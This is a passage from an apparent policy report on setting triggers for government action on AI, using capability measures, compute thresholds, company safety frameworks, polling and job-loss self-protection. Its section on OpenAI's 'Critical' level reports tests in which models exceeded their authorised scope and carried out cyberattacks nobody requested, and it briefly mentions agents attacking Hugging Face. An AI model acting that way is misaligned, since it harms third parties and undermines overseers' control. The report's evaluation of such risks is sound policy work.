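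As models approach the limit of what a measure can test, technical choices affect the results more. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%, while earlier models' horizons changed less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), by a pseudonymous analyst, allowed for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to nearly five months of progress if horizons double every four months. To guard against this error, the official could also divide the trigger by 2.3, lowering it to just over an hour. She should also not assume that the doubling time will stay constant. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian,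 2026), going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

METR updated the measure in November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues added more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the old set. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models were weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Longer tasks extend the measure's range but are slow to calibrate, since a single human attempt at a 160-hour task takes a month.

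When a trigger is reached also depends on which work the indicator covers. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter time horizons on real work, and slower growth, than benchmark trends imply. OpenAI's agents had an estimated 46% success rate on research tasks of two to four hours, so they were only just reaching the 2.5-hour trigger in autumn 2026, about a year after AI had passed it on METR's tasks. METR's figure seems the better guide for cyberattacks, because an attacker can check at once whether a break-in has worked. The data on real work are closer to what a labour ministry needs to know about office jobs.

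### The compute threshold in EU law

The European Union chose a trigger that is much easier to measure. Under its AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It must then test the model for serious risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025.

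Developers plan their computing budgets in advance, so regulators can learn of a powerful model before anyone knows what it can do. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of *tokens*, the short pieces of text on which the model trains. The Chinese firm DeepSeek reports that its V3 model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. This gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold, although V3 competed with some of the best models of its time.

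Capable models can therefore fall below the threshold, and more will as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given performance falls threefold a year, a result that took 10²⁵ operations in 2023 takes about 4 × 10²³ in 2026. Meanwhile, the biggest training runs have kept growing, so the threshold may soon cover models that are no longer remarkable. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so it had passed the threshold before the Act became law.

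The Act provides ways to correct both errors. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model does not pose the risks in question. The Commission can also change the threshold. Crossing the threshold triggers duties but leaves room for judgement, which seems better than a purely automatic rule or a vague promise to keep watch.

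A legally binding trigger can still be revoked. In October 2023 President Biden ordered US developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so developers no longer had to report under it when a model passed that threshold.

### OpenAI's "Critical" level

AI companies have set their own triggers, based on what a model can do. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI was to halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

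In February 2026 OpenAI launched the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity, the level below Critical. In August it said it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra was Critical, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical, about seven months after the February launch. Two days later the company began releasing Astra. According to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), only a small group of testers would get its full cyber abilities, and the public version would refuse advanced cyber requests.

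The trigger led OpenAI to pause some work and restrict access to the model's most dangerous abilities. But the pause was short and the release went ahead, and OpenAI itself decided which safeguards were sufficient, even though it wanted to sell the model.

Outsiders who want to judge that decision face conflicting evidence. OpenAI tested whether models given a hard or impossible task would go beyond their authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards used in its public version, and Astra in none. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found the opposite ranking. In the institute's simulations, a pre-release Astra with the cyber safeguards switched off carried out an attack nobody had requested in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for Sol. The tasks and versions differed,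 so both results may be correct. A minister who had promised to act if Astra exceeded its authority would still have to decide whether to rely on the 0% or the 29.2%. OpenAI has since shelved the planned release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In 2023, Anthropic went further than most companies by promising to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It removed that promise from version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

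Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast the field moved, and the careful one would no longer be able to do safety research on the best models. It also thought that a company acting alone could not achieve some of the safeguards Anthropic had demanded of itself, and that tests were too imprecise to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. In place of the pledge, it promised to publish safety goals and regular risk reports.

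The first argument has some force, since a pause by one company does little if its rivals catch up within months. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and a promise that applies only when it is easy to keep gives the public little protection. Chris Painter of METR, quoted in TIME's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), worried that without clear thresholds danger could build up gradually, with no single moment that would cause alarm. Commercial pressure would also remain however the promise was worded. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its safety measures could slow it relative to less constrained competitors, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports.

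Anthropic kept other thresholds. One that soon became relevant is the point at which AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by then the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development.

In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that the speed-up was less than twofold, but the private version of the same report said it was "plausible" that the company had exceeded a factor of two overall, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but found it plausible that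 those models had already crossed the threshold.

The philosopher Toby Ord reads the evidence differently because Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump. Allowing for that, he estimates from the benchmark scores that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast. Outsiders cannot settle the question because parts of METR's report are redacted. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details would help other developers go faster.

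Anthropic then decided for itself that it had met the threshold. It announced this in a stock-market filing on 10 November, quoted by Zinner (2026) in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, and based the judgment on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier it had released Claude Mythos 5.2 and said in an accompanying document that this model probably had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible, because one is about a model and the other about the company's whole research effort. Acting on expected models also follows the trigger formula. But Rodriguez notes that Anthropic said only that it was evaluating the implications, not what it would do. McCandlish had promised a report on where the company stands against its policy.

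### Should a trigger bind?

Anthropic's experience supports binding triggers, because those who set a threshold often have reasons to soften it as they approach it. A legislature can make softening harder by fixing the level and the response in advance and requiring a public vote to change either. Agreeing in advance also saves time. If parliament passes a law now that ministers can bring into force in three months, the trigger in the illustrative case rises from a horizon of 2.5 hours to one of 95 hours. The government can then wait for much stronger evidence, provided somebody can measure a horizon that long.

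Sarma and colleagues advise against letting indicators trigger policy automatically. AI has already passed professional examinations and spread to consumers very quickly, but policy did not change dramatically in response to any single milestone. They think this is partly because thresholds are hard to specify in advance and people dispute their importance when a system reaches them. The right response also depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee.

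The record can also support the opposite conclusion. Few of those milestones had a planned response, so it is not surprising that none followed. Sarma and colleagues recommend explicit triggers for reassessment, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, or AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. By Anthropic's count, in August 2026 Claude was doing about a quarter of the company's research work from start to finish under human supervision, up from almost none early in the year.

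A reasonable compromise is to require a decision when the indicator reaches the trigger, without fixing in advance what that decision will be. Within about 30 days, a named minister must either start the prepared measure or explain why not, and publish the decision. A false alarm would then take up a month's work, but the government could not ignore a real one without public explanation. An automatic rule may be better when the danger develops quickly and the response is inexpensive and reversible, such as restricting access to a model for a few weeks, because 30 days could be too long to wait.

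### Four ways a trigger can fail

| Failure | How it shows | What the official can do in advance |
|---|---|---|
| The measure is saturated | The best systems complete the hardest tasks, and the margins of error widen with each new model | Set the trigger well inside the measurable range, and treat an unreadable result as a crossing |
| People dispute the reading | Two competent testers publish different results, or the trigger lies inside the margin of error | Name the tester, the test and the end of the range that counts |
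| The trigger has no owner | The indicator passes the level and nobody has to answer by any date | Give one office the duty to respond, and pay for the measurements |
| Its authors revise it as it comes due | Proposals to redefine the level appear as readings approach it | Require notice, published reasons and outside approval for any change |

The third failure can affect the measurement as well as the response. METR does not promise to test every notable model, and after its May 2026 update its page listed three recent models without a time horizon. A government that ties a law to another organization's measurements should fund them or have a substitute ready.

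For the retraining programme, the official could draft a trigger based on payroll records. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that the ministry wants extra course places open before the number of junior office jobs falls by 10%. If the number is falling by 0.25 percentage points a month and new places take 12 months to open, the trigger is a fall of 7%. The statistics office would publish the figure every quarter, and the employment minister would have 30 days to release the money or explain the refusal to parliament. If the fall sped up to 0.5 points a month, the trigger would move to 4%, so the ministry has to check the speed of the fall each quarter as well as its size.

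## How the public responds to forecasts

In surveys, giving people a date for an AI forecast seems to change their views on policy very little. Researchers were testing the idea that voters who heard, for example, that AI could do most office work by 2030 might worry more about their jobs and press the government to pay for retraining. A minister may hope for this effect, because a measure prepared in advance still needs votes and money.

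### An experiment with three dates

The political scientists Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced, and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University ran the most direct test. They randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to four groups, according to the abstract reproduced in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). Three groups read a forecast that "transformative AI" would cause job losses, with the date given as 2026, 2030 or 2060. The control group received no date.

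UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes the rest of the survey, which ran in March 2024. In each forecast, experts predicted that machine learning and robotics could replace people in many kinds of work, including programming, legal administration, teaching and nursing. Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's, and said how sure they were. They also rated their worry about losing their jobs and their support for policies including retraining, a universal basic income, limits on automation and more money for AI research.

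Menon and Zhang found that forecasts with nearer dates generally did not make people more worried, and did not raise support for retraining, a basic income or limits on automation. Taken together, the three groups that had read a forecast were modestly more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but their policy preferences were no different.

The university's article contradicts itself about whether shorter timelines made people more anxious about losing their jobs. It first says that they did, slightly, but later says that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised this worry. The second statement fits the abstract. The first probably comes from confusing the effect of reading any forecast with the effect of reading an early one, so the official should not repeat it.

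A small effect on policy preferences could still exist. If the four groups were equal, each had about 610 people. For a policy that half the public supports, a simple comparison of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 8 percentage points. Comparing the three forecast groups combined with the control group lowers the detectable change to between 6 and 7 points. Answers on a finer scale would improve precision somewhat. A forecast that persuaded 3% of voters could decide a close vote, but an experiment of this size would probably miss that effect.

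### Whether people believe the date

Menon and Zhang suggest that the 2060 forecast may have raised worry because it seemed more credible than claims of imminent disruption. A simple model shows how an early date could have less effect than a later one. Suppose a person already expects AI to take her job in a certain year and moves part of the way towards the forecast:

new date = old date + w × (forecast date − old date),

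where w is the weight she gives the forecast, from 0 to 1. If she expects 2060 and gives a forecast of 2045 a weight of 0.5, she moves her date forward by 7.5 years. If she finds a forecast of 2030 far-fetched and gives it a weight of 0.1, she moves it by only 3 years.

This explanation is plausible but untested, because the experiment did not examine how credible people found the forecasts. The 2060 result may also mean less than it seems, because one forecast can have a statistically significant effect while another falls just short, even when the two effects are almost the same size. Credibility also cannot explain all the results, since the one date that raised worry did not raise support for any policy.

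AI systems have become much more capable since March 2024, and the forecast for 2030, then six years away, is now about four years away, so more people might believe it. The forecast for 2026 has fared badly. In December 2025, *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, by Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues, reported no systematic evidence yet of widespread job losses. People who remember failed forecasts may give the next one less weight.

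The finding about policy has more support than the finding about worry, because Zhang had reached a similar result before ChatGPT. The Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019) summarises three experiments in which she made people more aware of workplace automation. Their greater awareness did not increase support for policies to prepare workers, nor did it reduce opposition to globalisation. The lack of effect in both 2019 and 2024 suggests a lasting pattern, but only a new experiment could show whether it has held over the past two years.

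In *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, Bottan and Preuss (2026) registered a plan to show 1,500 people one of three videos in June 2026 and then ask them about redistribution and AI regulation. One video explains how technology can replace workers, another how it can make them more productive, and the third covers an unrelated topic in economics. The experiment varies what people are told about how AI affects jobs rather than when, so it could show that a different kind of message works better than a date.

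### Why a nearer date may not win support

Menon and Zhang drew on *construal level theory*, which holds that people think about distant events in abstract terms and near ones in concrete terms. A year before a friend's wedding, for example, a guest may think mainly about love and celebration, but the day before, they may think mainly about what to wear and how to get there. If the theory is right, people should imagine mass unemployment in 2060 vaguely, but think of practical problems like next month's rent when they imagine unemployment in 2026.

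The theory has since come into doubt. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, repeated one of its founding experiments as part of a study with 11,775 participants in 27 countries and regions. Participants chose between two descriptions of everyday actions, one stating the purpose and the other the concrete step. For locking a door, for instance, these can be "securing the house" and "putting a key in the lock". If the theory is right, people who imagine the distant future should choose the purpose more often.

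The original experiment found a difference of 0.92 standard deviations in abstract thinking between the near-future and distant-future groups. The replication found 0.08, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.003 to 0.16. If scores are normally distributed, the original effect means that a random person from the distant-future group would think more abstractly than one from the near-future group about 74% of the time. The replication's effect lowers that to 52%, where 50% would mean no difference. Most participants were young, with an average age of 21.6, and the replication did not test whether concrete thinking changes attitudes. Still, if a nearer date hardly makes people think more concretely, there is little reason to expect it to change their politics in that way.

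People may also doubt the policy rather than the danger. In *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (2012), the political scientists Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews used survey experiments in the United States to study why people give less weight to policy benefits that arrive late. People may be impatient, or they may doubt that the benefits will arrive, for instance because a later government could cancel the programme. The results pointed more to doubt than to impatience.

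The distinction matters when the ministry decides what to tell people. Suppose a citizen values a programme at

V = cβᵗB,

where B is the benefit, t the number of years until it arrives, β her patience from one year to the next, and c her confidence that the government will deliver it. Take a benefit of 100 in ten years, with β at 0.97 and c at 0.4 (illustrative numbers). The programme is worth about 29 to her. If the benefit comes five years sooner, the value rises to 34. If her confidence rises from 0.4 to 0.6 instead, it rises to 44. A forecast that AI will arrive early may convince her that she will need retraining sooner, but it does not make her more confident that the ministry can provide it.

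People also tend to think that AI will take other people's jobs rather than their own. *Substance or Spectacle?*, a paper from the Phoenix Center, a US policy institute, analysed a Pew Research Center survey. Nearly three in four workers were concerned about what AI would mean for workers in general, but only one in three were concerned for themselves. Heavy users of AI were as worried about society as light users but more worried about their own jobs. They may know better which of their tasks AI can do, although people whose jobs are most exposed to AI may also use it more.

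Even workers who lose out may not blame AI. Antoniades and colleagues cite research in which workers attributed their economic insecurity to trade and immigration rather than automation. Their own study suggests that voters respond to economic changes where they live. They compared US counties in the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections, using job advertisements to measure how much AI increased the demand for labour. An increase of one standard deviation in this measure was associated with a Democratic vote share 3.4 points higher. They attribute this partly to moderate voters rewarding the party in power for a better local job market, and partly to educated workers, who lean Democratic, moving into the area. The increase amounts to only about 0.1% in the share of AI vacancies, so such a large estimate needs confirmation.

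Antoniades and colleagues also doubt that answers in survey experiments carry over to real behaviour, because the experiments prompt people to imagine losing their jobs to AI. They point out that Andrew Yang built his 2020 presidential campaign around technological unemployment and failed to win broad support. If such prompts exaggerate people's reactions, it is even more surprising that Menon and Zhang's forecasts did not change policy preferences. But one paragraph in a survey is a weak stimulus compared with months of news coverage or seeing a neighbour lose their job.

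### Whether warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms

Some critics of long-range AI forecasts fear that talk of human extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom between February and June 2024.

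Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they all read alike. A control group saw no headlines. Everyone then rated various harms and benefits on questions such as whether AI could cause them, how likely they were within ten years and how much they would matter.

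In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, headlines about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. The best evidence that they distract people from those harms came from the second experiment, where they lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses, and without a correction, chance alone would make three or four look significant at the usual 5% level. The third and largest experiment found a small change in the opposite direction, which could also be chance.

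In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophes. *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence wave 2* also suggests that the two kinds of concern go together, since people who agreed with a statement putting ethical problems first tended to agree with one calling AI a significant danger. On a scale from −3 to +3, Americans gave the first statement an average of 1.4 and the second 1.2.

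The official can therefore mention long-range dangers without much fear that the public will stop caring about fraud or bias. The experiments are less informative about her own government, because a survey participant can be very worried about everything at once, while a parliament that spends a month on a bill about superintelligence has a month less for one about scams.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages on 1,063 people, in which risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise and existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The paper was written to help campaigners mobilise the public, so officials should read it as advocates' research, although its ranking matches Hoes and Gilardi's findings. Even the highest-ranked messages may achieve little. Menon and Zhang's forecasts were about jobs, and support for policies did not rise.

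Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* that politicising AI reduces its potential to mobilise people. If they are right, a minister who uses a forecast to attack the opposition could lose some of the support the forecast was meant to win.

### What members of the public made of the UK scenarios

A scenario gives people more to respond to than a date does. With support from the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the Government Office for Science commissioned the research company Thinks to discuss the Office's five 2023 scenarios with 32 members of the public. The aim was to learn how people saw the risks, opportunities and plausibility of each scenario, and what they thought might lead to a better future.

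The participants agreed that safety mattered more than other factors, such as how capable AI becomes. They found the risks tangible and easy to imagine, but the main opportunities harder to grasp or value. They held government and regulators responsible for the safe development and use of AI and for protecting jobs. They thought organisations that use AI had to follow the rules and behave ethically to earn the public's trust.

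The demand that government protect jobs is encouraging for a labour ministry, but the scenarios probably contributed to it. The Office had deliberately left out any largely favourable future and any new action by the UK government. People who read five troubling stories in which ministers take no new action are likely to say that ministers should act. They also did not have to choose between protecting jobs and, say, shortening hospital waiting lists.

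The exercise was smaller and quicker than the Office wanted, and experts told the Office that large-scale public dialogue would be needed to inform AI safety rules. Percentages would mean little with only 32 participants, but the results help show what people are likely to ask. A minister who presents these scenarios in public should expect to be asked "who is responsible?" and have an answer ready.

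### How wording changes the polls

Many polls show majorities for strict AI regulation, but most people have not thought much about AI policy. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that promotes work on AI risk, Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center said that 95% of US adults had heard at least a little about AI. People who have heard only a little may not form an opinion until a pollster calls, and that opinion can depend heavily on the question.

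In spring 2023, after AI experts and entrepreneurs called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, several pollsters asked Americans whether they supported one. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation associated with the effective altruism movement, found less support than the polling company YouGov and thought its more neutral framing might explain the difference. Polls on regulation differ more. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* reports that a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that promotes moral concern for more kinds of beings, possibly including AI, found majority support for an outright ban on AI smarter than humans.

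| Poll of US adults | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harris for the research organisation MITRE, November 2022 | Government regulation of AI | 82% in favour |
| Monmouth University, January 2023 | A federal agency that regulates AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines | 55% in favour, 41% against |
| YouGov, 2023 | A pause on AI research, in several framings | 58–61% in favour, 19–23% against |
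| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | A pause on AI research, in more neutral terms | 51% in favour, 25% against |
| Sentience Institute, 2023 | A ban on artificial general intelligence smarter than humans | 63% in favour |

Support for regulation was 27 points lower when the question named a federal agency. The two polls also differed in their samples and answer options, so wording may not explain the whole gap. But people often like a goal more than the institution that would pursue it, so a question that names the agency is a better guide for a minister who wants to create one. More people supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI in one poll than supported a pause on research in Rethink Priorities' survey, even though a ban is more drastic. Many respondents probably expressed a general dislike of such AI without considering what a ban would involve.

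The format of a question can also raise support, because some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) gives the wording of the Sentience Institute's items, which respondents rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The measure of support for slowing AI down averages three of them. Two begin with "I support", one with "I oppose", and the researchers reverse the score of the last:

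score = [x₁ + x₂ + (8 − x₃)] / 3.

A respondent who answers 6 to everything scores (6 + 6 + 2)/3, or about 4.7, on support for regulation, even though she has both supported and opposed the same regulation. With one statement on each side, she would score a neutral 4. The measure of support for bans averages three statements that all begin with "I support", so she scores 6 on it. The reverse-scored item removes part of the bias from the regulation measure, but the bans measure has no such item.

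Bottan and Preuss plan to measure another effect of wording. Half of their participants see the phrase "Thinking about the advances in AI tools" before the questions, and the other half see only the questions. If the first group gives clearly different answers, a ministry could get a different result by mentioning AI before asking about redistribution.

Answers about dates are just as sensitive to wording. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey, the median American expected AI with "general intelligence" within two years and "human-level AI" within five, although many readers would take the two phrases to mean the same thing. The two-year date has passed. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) reports a survey of 1,026 people in Sweden about whether AI would lead to computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as humans. Only 28.4% expected this, and most of them thought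 it was more than 20 years away.

The Swedish and American surveys differ in more than wording, and definitions do not explain every gap between forecasts. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports an earlier survey of Americans, in which respondents with computer science or engineering degrees expected high-level machine intelligence sooner than the experts surveyed by AI Impacts did. These respondents' forecasts largely overlapped with the public's. A pilot survey that used the experts' definition gave similar results. In the Forecasting Research Institute's more recent panel, however, the public expected slower progress than experts did. These results do not give the official a sound basis for telling her minister that the public expects AGI by any particular year.

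More recent figures look even more favourable to regulation. The newsletter *Artificial Debates* reports that 65% of people think AI is developing too fast, 85% want stronger laws to make it safe, and only 10% have confidence in voluntary industry guidelines. The newsletter uses these numbers to criticise AI companies' leaders, and the official would need the pollster, the date and the exact question before quoting them. The wording matters because "stronger laws to make AI safe" mentions a benefit that almost everyone wants without mentioning any cost.

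The dated polls and experiments described here all took place, or were due to finish, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so they cannot show whether that summer's events changed opinion. It is reasonable to expect more support for regulation after real incidents, but to establish that, a pollster would have to repeat an earlier question word for word. If one poll asked about a federal agency in 2023 and another asked about safety laws in autumn 2026, a 20-point rise in support could come entirely from the change in wording.

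### Before the minister announces a date

Suppose the minister's draft speech says that AI could replace half of office workers by 2030. The official can advise that this claim might make listeners slightly more concerned about unemployment, but that she has no good evidence it will win votes for the retraining programme. Changing 2030 to 2028 would probably only increase the risk of being publicly wrong. If the predicted year passes without mass layoffs, opponents will quote the speech whenever the ministry asks for money.

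There can still be good reasons to publish a forecast. Colleges and employers need one for their own planning, and voters are entitled to know what the government assumes. A range of years, published with the conditions it depends on, serves these purposes better than a single year, even if it makes a less interesting headline.

To win support for the programme, the ministry could say more about it. If people mainly doubt that the benefits will arrive, they need to know who is responsible, when the first courses open and what happens if the ministry misses the deadline. The ministry could publicise the rule that makes the employment minister respond within 30 days when junior office jobs fall by a set amount, because people could check whether the government kept to it. According to *Actual and Perceived Concern for Future Generations* (2026), people misjudge how widely others share their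 concern for future generations, and correcting this might also increase support for long-term policies.

None of these alternatives has a proven effect on support for AI policy, so the ministry should test them before the speech. It could show one group the forecast date, show another the promise of delivery, and show a third neither. It would need about 1,570 people in each group, or some 4,700 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points between two groups. The survey should also ask what people intend to do themselves, since a worried office worker may sign up for an evening course or save money instead of asking the government for anything.

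## How people and firms protect themselves, and what that does to public action

An office worker who believes that AI will take her job can save more, take a course or move to safer work before the government acts. If many people do the same, a government retraining programme will open in a labour market that has already changed. Voters who have paid for their own protection may also see less need for the programme.

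### Three ways to deal with a possible loss

Ehrlich and Becker (1972), in *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*, distinguished three ways of dealing with a risk. A person can buy insurance, which pays out if the loss occurs. She can also make the loss smaller, which they called *self-insurance*, or make it less likely, which they called *self-protection*. For a house fire, these could be an insurance policy, a sprinkler and safe wiring. Outside economics, "self-protection" usually covers all three.

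If p is the chance of the loss and L its size, the person wants to keep

p(x)·L(y) + x + y

as low as possible, where x is what she spends on lowering the chance and y what she spends on lowering the size. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, found that the average US worker sees a 20% chance of losing her job to AI within two years. If that would cost her $100,000 in wages (an illustrative figure), her expected loss is $20,000.

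Savings don't change a worker's chance of losing her job (p), but they can reduce her loss if it happens (L), because with six months' pay in the bank she can turn down a bad job. Retraining can lower either one. A course that makes her more useful to her present employer lowers the chance of dismissal, while learning a second trade shortens her time out of work if she is dismissed. Changing occupation before any layoffs lowers p the most, but she may have to accept lower pay from the first day.

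Insurance can also reward her for retraining. At a fair price, each dollar of cover costs p/(1 − p) dollars, where p is her risk of losing her job, and she pays only if she keeps it. If retraining cuts that risk from 20% to 15%, the price falls from 25 cents to about 18 cents. The blog Healthcare Economist explains that this reward disappears if insurers cannot see what precautions people take. People with cover may then take fewer precautions, a problem known as *moral hazard*. With automation, thousands of policyholders might also claim at once, which would be difficult for a private insurer.

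She could also buy shares in AI companies, hoping the shares will gain value if AI replaces her. In the *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) model, this helps only partly because households cannot buy the restricted shares that go to AI owners.

For some risks from AI, a person can do very little alone.

| Risk | What one person or firm can do | What takes collective action |
|---|---|---|
| Losing a job to AI | Save, retrain, change occupation | Support incomes if there are too few jobs |
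| AI-enabled fraud | Ring back before sending money | Pursue the criminals, set duties for banks |
| An AI-assisted attack on the power grid | Keep batteries and water at home | Secure the grid |
| A misaligned superintelligence | Almost nothing | Limit the development of dangerous systems |

Even in the first row, protecting one worker may leave another worse off. If 1,000 people retrain for 200 vacancies, 800 of them will have paid for a course without getting one of the jobs.

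Ihori and McGuire's *National Adversity* (2008) applies Ehrlich and Becker's distinction to whole countries. A small country can secure its own grid, but it has about as little influence over superintelligence as a single worker has over national policy.

### Why the course beats the campaign

Suppose a course costs $3,000 and cuts the worker's risk from 20% to 15%. It saves her $5,000 on average, for an average net gain of $2,000. She could instead give the $3,000 to a campaign for a public programme that would be worth $10,000 to each of a million workers. If her gift raises the campaign's chance of success by one in a million, her own expected benefit is one cent.

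The same gift is worth $10,000 to the million workers together, twice as much as the course. If they all gave, and every gift helped equally, the campaign would succeed and each worker would gain $7,000. But each would do even better by keeping her $3,000 while the others gave. The course also starts next month, while the programme may take years.

People do still act together, because voting takes an hour rather than $3,000, many people care about what happens to others, and a union can collect a little from every member. The example shows only why someone thinking of her own interest will usually sign up for the course first.

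It also assumes that she knows her risk. A course that cuts the risk by a quarter is worth $3,000 only if that risk is above 12%. Workers who use AI on the job put their risk at 25% on average and those who don't put it at 18%, but a minority with high estimates pulls both averages up. About 40% of workers who use AI and 53% of those who don't put their risk below 5%, so they would not pay. Those who would pay may be overestimating their risk, since Hartley and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of AI on vacancies or layoffs in exposed occupations. A worker whose true risk is 4% would lose $2,000 on average by taking the course.

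### What students study

Students' behaviour is the easiest to measure, because colleges count enrolments. Higher Ed Dive's *Undergraduate enrollment inched up this fall, while master's dips 3.7%* (2026) reports that computer science lost 12.4% of its undergraduates at four-year US colleges in a year, while engineering and health each grew by more than 6%. Rembert's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* reports that computer science programmes lost 18.4% of their undergraduates and 27.1% of their graduate students over two years. These figures are preliminary and cover 46% of reporting institutions. A fall in foreign enrolment may explain part of the graduate decline.

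The students may be responding to the job market more than to forecasts. In 2024 unemployment among recent computer science graduates was already 7%, about 3 percentage points above the overall rate.

It is less clear whether students are avoiding AI-exposed work in general. Goldman Sachs scored more than 180 degree subjects by the risk that AI will displace people in the jobs their graduates take. *College students are voting with their feet on AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the bank found a statistically significant shift away from risky subjects. But Eckhardt and Goldschlag, of the US research organisation Economic Innovation Group, found that enrolment in the most exposed degrees was 8% higher in 2025 than in 2017. They also found that more exposed subjects tended to do worse between 2024 and 2025, though this result fell just short of statistical significance.

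The two analyses probably disagree largely because they classify engineering, a growing subject, differently. Goldman treats it as fairly safe, while Eckhardt and Goldschlag count it among the most exposed subjects because AI can do many of an engineer's tasks. Their measure does not separate tasks where AI helps engineers from tasks where it replaces them. The official should therefore check what "exposed" means before she tells the minister that students are avoiding subjects because of AI.

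Some students protect themselves by moving towards AI. The Los Angeles Times' *As computer science enrollments drop, artificial intelligence classes fill up* (2026) describes a psychology student in Virginia with no coding background who is taking a minor in AI to stand out to employers. In a poll reported by Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* (2026), 16% of students said they had changed their major because of AI, but that figure alone does not show whether they moved towards AI or away from it.

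A field experiment could separate the effect of information from the effect of the job market. Chuan et al. (2026), in *Adapting to AI*, plan to tell some undergraduates at a large state university how AI has changed various occupations, then use official records to track their courses, degrees and later employment.

The health figures may be the most useful ones for the ministry. Lichtenberg notes that nursing schools have limited capacity and that engineers take four or five years to train. If young people already want to become nurses, paying for more places could achieve more than persuading them to retrain.

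### Saving and retraining

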